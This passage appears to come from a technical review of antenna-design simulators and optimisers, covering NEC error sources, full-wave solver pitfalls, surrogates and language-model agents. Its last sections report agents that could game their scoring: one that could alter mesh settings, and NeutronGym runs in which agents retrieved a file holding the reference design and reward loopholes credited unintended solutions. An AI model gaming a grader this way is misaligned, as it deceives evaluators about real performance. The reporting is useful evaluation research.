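The new kernel makes no visible difference for close parallel wires. In Burke's test, it reduced the error in a segment's effect on itself from about one part in a thousand to one in a million, yet the two kernels gave practically the same impedance. The remaining error comes from assuming that the current is spread evenly around each wire. Dividing the surface into patches corrects this, but Burke used eight patches around each conductor. That gives at least eight times as many unknowns as a wire model with segments as long as the patches, and the matrix takes at least 500 times as long to solve.

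Burke considers a result very likely to be right if NEC-4 and NEC-5 agree, because their methods are mostly independent. But for the parallel wires, the two programs nearly agree and are both wrong.

Linden's seven-wire antenna has the same difficulty at its sharpest corner. The two wires there are 2 mm thick and meet at 9.7 degrees, so their axes stay within two diameters of each other for about 24 mm from the corner, more than a third of the shorter wire's length. NEC-5 would probably model this corner better than NEC-2, but rerunning the antenna in NEC-5 with ordinary wires would not show whether the computed current there is right.

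Burke gives no figures for steps in radius or for angles sharper than the square loop's right angles. The loop result shows that NEC-5 remains stable when segments lie inside one another at a corner, but there is no patch model or measurement of the loop to check whether the answer is correct.

NEC-5 is also worse than NEC-4 in some cases. It represents the current with straight lines instead of sine waves, so it needs more segments to find a dipole's resonant frequency. Burke suggests that NEC-4 may remain the better choice for Yagis, where that frequency is critical. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory no longer maintains or supports NEC-5, according to its *nec v50*.

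### Solvers that mesh solid metal

A full-wave solver divides the space around an antenna into small cells and computes the fields throughout that space. The metal can have any shape, and the current can crowd to one side of a conductor. Two pieces of metal that overlap become one piece, so a full-wave solver has no equivalent of NEC-2's error at crossing wires.

Rolla and colleagues (2024) used the full-wave solver XFdtd and built on the methods of GENETIS, a collaboration that evolves antennas for neutrino telescopes. Their algorithm joins up to seven shapes, which can be cuboids, cylinders, cones or spheres. One group of shapes connects to the feed line and another to ground. A collision checker rejects any new or changed shape that would make the two groups overlap.

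This check screens out poor antennas. It does not guard against solver errors, because XFdtd would model the short circuit as a short circuit and the antenna's bad score would usually be accurate. The check also excludes some good designs, such as loops, in which metal connects the two sides of the feed. Rolla and colleagues accept this because they were looking for dipole-like antennas.

One of Rolla and colleagues' runs rewarded gain towards the horizon and penalised it overhead. By generation 95 it had found a dipole-like design with a score of 0.8791. By generation 142 it had added a third cylinder to the side, which raised the score to 0.8801. Under their formula, an antenna like this would need only about 0.03 dB more average gain towards the horizon to improve its score that much. The cylinder strengthens the pattern on one side and weakens it on the other, but an overall improvement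 this small could be an error caused by the mesh. They don't report simulating the two designs with a finer mesh or measuring them.

Full-wave solvers are also slow. Most generations of 120 antennas took up to about 100 minutes at a supercomputing centre, including time in the queue. Five or nine simulations ran at once, so each antenna took up to about four or eight minutes, respectively. At 100 minutes per generation, the longest run, of 441 generations, would take about a month.

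### What full-wave errors depend on

A full-wave solver replaces NEC's geometry rules with other conditions. The cells must be small enough, the outer boundary must behave like the real surroundings, and the model of the feed must resemble the real feed. *Curved Monopoles and Yagi-Uda Arrays for Low-Angle HF Skywave Radiation* (Salmani Arani, Shahidi and Zhang, 2026) reports problems with all three in HFSS, a widely used commercial solver, during the design of 15 MHz radar antennas that stand on soil.

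The mesh was too coarse to resolve the field next to the antenna's tubes, which are 5 cm in radius. The current calculated from the field 6 or 15 cm from a tube's axis was up to 50% too low. At 30 and 60 cm, the results agreed to within about 5%. The feed caused a smaller discrepancy. HFSS and a thin-wire program used different models of the feed gap, and the reactances they computed differed by about 7 ohms, which is a lot for an antenna with a resistance of 14 ohms.

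The boundary of the simulated box caused the largest error, because HFSS assumes empty space beyond it when computing the gain. But waves leaving at a low angle reflect off the soil hundreds of metres away, and for vertical antennas the reflection largely cancels the direct wave. Salmani Arani and colleagues therefore took the currents from HFSS and added the reflection themselves. The table shows the average forward gain of three arrays, each with three elements, over moist soil. The corrected figures exclude losses.

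| Array | HFSS's own gain (dBi) | Corrected gain (dBi) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight elements, about a quarter-wavelength long | 6.52 | 3.57 |
| Straight elements, about 0.73 wavelengths long | 3.14 | 6.62 |
| Curved elements, about 0.73 wavelengths long | 7.65 | 8.85 |

HFSS computed 3.4 dB more gain for the short straight array than for the long one, but the corrected gain is 3 dB lower for the short array. A search that maximised the uncorrected HFSS gain would therefore choose the wrong array. Shape-dependent errors of this kind make NEC-2 risky in a search, and HFSS has one here even though it doesn't use a thin-wire approximation.

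A version of the average gain test also showed that, in one run over a perfect ground, only 60% of the input power appeared in the computed far field, because the ground did not continue beyond the metal screen under the antenna. The computed gain was about 2.2 dB too low, so a search would have undervalued the design.

### Searching with a fast model and checking with a slow one

Salmani Arani and colleagues ran their widest search with a thin-wire program they wrote using the reduced kernel, not with HFSS. The program took about 1.5 seconds per design, while a full HFSS check took about eight minutes.

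They searched with *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the score of every untested design and the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then simulates the design with the largest expected improvement over the current best. Each run needed 60 to 80 simulations, compared with the 9,000 that Linden's genetic algorithm needed to find an acceptable crooked-wire antenna, but the radar array had only seven variables.

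Fewer simulations give the program fewer chances to pick a large error, but the benefit is limited. The highest of 60 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 9,000 averages 3.8. Bayesian optimisation also uses earlier scores to choose new designs, rather than drawing them at random. If a design gets a falsely high score, the statistical model will predict high scores for similar designs, and the search will move towards them.

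In this case, the best designs still performed well when checked with HFSS. The table compares the thin-wire program's predictions for three of them with results based on HFSS's currents.

| Design | Thin-wire gain (dBi) | HFSS-based gain (dBi) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | 8.99 | 9.06 |
| Balanced | 8.75 | 8.66 |
| Easiest to match | 8.44 | 8.43 |

The differences are below 0.1 dB and go in both directions, so there is no sign that the search selected for simulator error. The search's encoding left little room for it to do so. Every element is a vertical tube that continues into a smooth arc, neighbouring segments on the arc differ in direction by only about 2 degrees, and the elements of the winning designs are more than 40 diameters apart. The only doubtful quantity is the ratio of segment length to wire radius (Δ/a). It is about 5, where Burke says the reduced kernel begins to lose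 accuracy.

Both columns use the same soil correction, so the comparison tests the currents but not that correction. Salmani Arani and colleagues plan to take measurements on scale models.

Searching with the thin-wire model and checking only the finalists in HFSS saves a lot of time. At 1.5 seconds each, the 760 thin-wire simulations of the array would take about 19 minutes, and the three HFSS checks would take about 24 minutes. Running all 760 in HFSS would take about four days. However, a check at the end can only reject false winners, not recover a good design that the thin-wire model scored too low. If all the finalists are false, the search has to start again with tighter limits.

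A more powerful search doesn't make the model more accurate. *Solving a PDE-constrained antenna design problem by mixed-integer programming* (2026) presents provably optimal Yagi antennas with up to seven elements. The proof applies to the model, which represents each element as a mesh of 40 triangles. If that mesh greatly overstated a design's score, an exact method would be certain to select that design, whereas a genetic algorithm might miss it. The published dimensions agree with the usual guidelines for Yagis, so a large error is unlikely here.

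### Neural networks in place of the simulator

A *surrogate* is a fast approximation, often a neural network, that learns from a simulator's results and then replaces the simulator during the search. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Electromagnetic and Nanophotonic Design* (2025) describes a network by Stanković and colleagues for designing Yagis, trained on up to a million antennas simulated with the method of moments.

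A network trained on NEC's output also learns NEC's errors. The usual test can't reveal them because it compares the network's predictions with NEC simulations held back from training, which contain the same errors. A network may smooth over an error that affects only a few training examples, but it will reproduce one that affects a whole class of shapes, such as antennas with closely spaced wires.

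The network adds its own errors, especially for designs unlike its training data. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) measures these for flat printed antennas. On test designs, the network mispredicted the frequency of least reflection by 0.72 GHz on average. The search then produced four antennas for frequencies between 22 and 30 GHz, and the full-wave solver CST simulated them again. Three matched the predictions to within 0.2 GHz in frequency and 1.5 dB in the depth of the reflection dip. The fourth missed at least one of those limits.

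The network thus predicted most of the optimised designs more accurately than average, the opposite of what the optimiser's curse would suggest. The paper attributes this to starting the search from many points and choosing among the results, which tended to favour designs that the network predicted well. Four antennas are too few to show how often that works. No one seems to have published a case in which a wire antenna's false score was traced to a network trained on NEC data.

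*Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (Dove and Waller, 2026) describes a neural network that trains while a second program searches for inputs on which the network disagrees with a full-wave simulator. The network handles two-dimensional wave scattering, not antennas, and the method removes only the network's errors, not the simulator's. A genetic algorithm could similarly expose NEC's errors by searching for the antennas on which NEC-2 and a patch-based solver disagree most. This would show which geometries to exclude before anyone searched for a good antenna.

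*Reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, also relies on a simulator to calculate that reward. It can need even more simulations than a genetic algorithm. *A Reusable Framework Based on Reinforcement Learning to Design Antennas* (2020) used 20,000 simulations for training alone, and its results are also simulated. Rolla and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust their genetic algorithm's settings, with training data from 200 runs of 250 generations. This was practical only because those runs matched shapes to a target shape and needed no antenna simulations. At 100 minutes per generation, the same training with XFdtd would have taken more than nine years.

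### Language-model agents

Language models can now write input files for a simulator, run the simulator and revise the design. AN-SOF's *can ai design antennas* describes an experiment in which a model designed a three-element Yagi for 28.5 MHz over three iterations. The model calculated sensible lengths and spacings, with the reflector 2.05 metres behind the driven element and the director 1.57 metres in front. But its first NEC file left out the spacings and put all three rods on the same line, overlapping one another.

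This was a mistake, not an exploit, because the model had not yet received a score. A check on the distance between wires, like the one built into NEC2++, would have caught it.

RFingAdam's *mcp-nec2-antenna* reduces the risk of such mistakes by giving agents five ready-made antenna types to run in NEC-2. Its *nec2_create_yagi* tool lists a name, the frequency, the number of directors and the height above ground as inputs. An agent that uses only these tools can't place wires freely, so it can't make them cross, but it also can't invent a new shape. An agent with terminal access could still bypass the tools by writing its own NEC file.

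Agents can also control the simulator's settings. In *TACS-RF* (2026), an agent designed a small antenna on a chip in HFSS and chose the ports, boundaries and mesh. A genetic algorithm can raise its score only by changing the antenna, but an agent with this much control could also do so by changing the mesh, even unintentionally. Running the final simulation with fixed settings that the agent can't change would prevent this.

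On the other hand, an agent can question a suspicious result, which a genetic algorithm can't do. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 use CST and other professional software to design an active satellite-navigation antenna, which combines a flat printed antenna, a filter and an amplifier on one circuit board. At first, the antenna's polarisation seemed stuck exactly at the limit of the specification. The agent tested whether the feed was the cause and ruled it out. It then found that it had been changing one dimension at a time and simulating too few frequencies. Changing two dimensions together solved the problem.

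The agent still missed differences between its models and the circuit board. It had simulated one junction in the amplifier as a crossing of four lines, but on the board only three lines met there, in a T-junction. A human engineer noticed this and other simplifications when reviewing the layout. The design took about two hours, but nobody had yet built or measured the board.

Hackaday's *bruteforcing accidental antenna designs* (2026) describes a hobbyist, Janne, who turned an optics simulator into an antenna optimiser. Language models wrote most of the code, so Janne added a check with openEMS, an established open-source solver. The check can expose programming errors in the new simulator, but it is less likely to catch errors in the method itself, because both programs step the fields forward in time on a grid and may share the same weaknesses.

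Salmani Arani, Rolla, Heinrichs and their colleagues report no design that was selected because of a solver error. The clearest recent account of such problems comes from outside antenna design. *NeutronGym* (2026) is a set of tasks in which language-model agents design instruments for neutron experiments and a physics simulator grades the results. Its developers found nine ways in which their own reward and task generator could give credit for unintended solutions. They also found that in four of seven trial runs, the agent used permitted tools to retrieve a file containing the reference design. A more accurate simulator would not have prevented this, because the agent did not need to exploit an error in the simulation.
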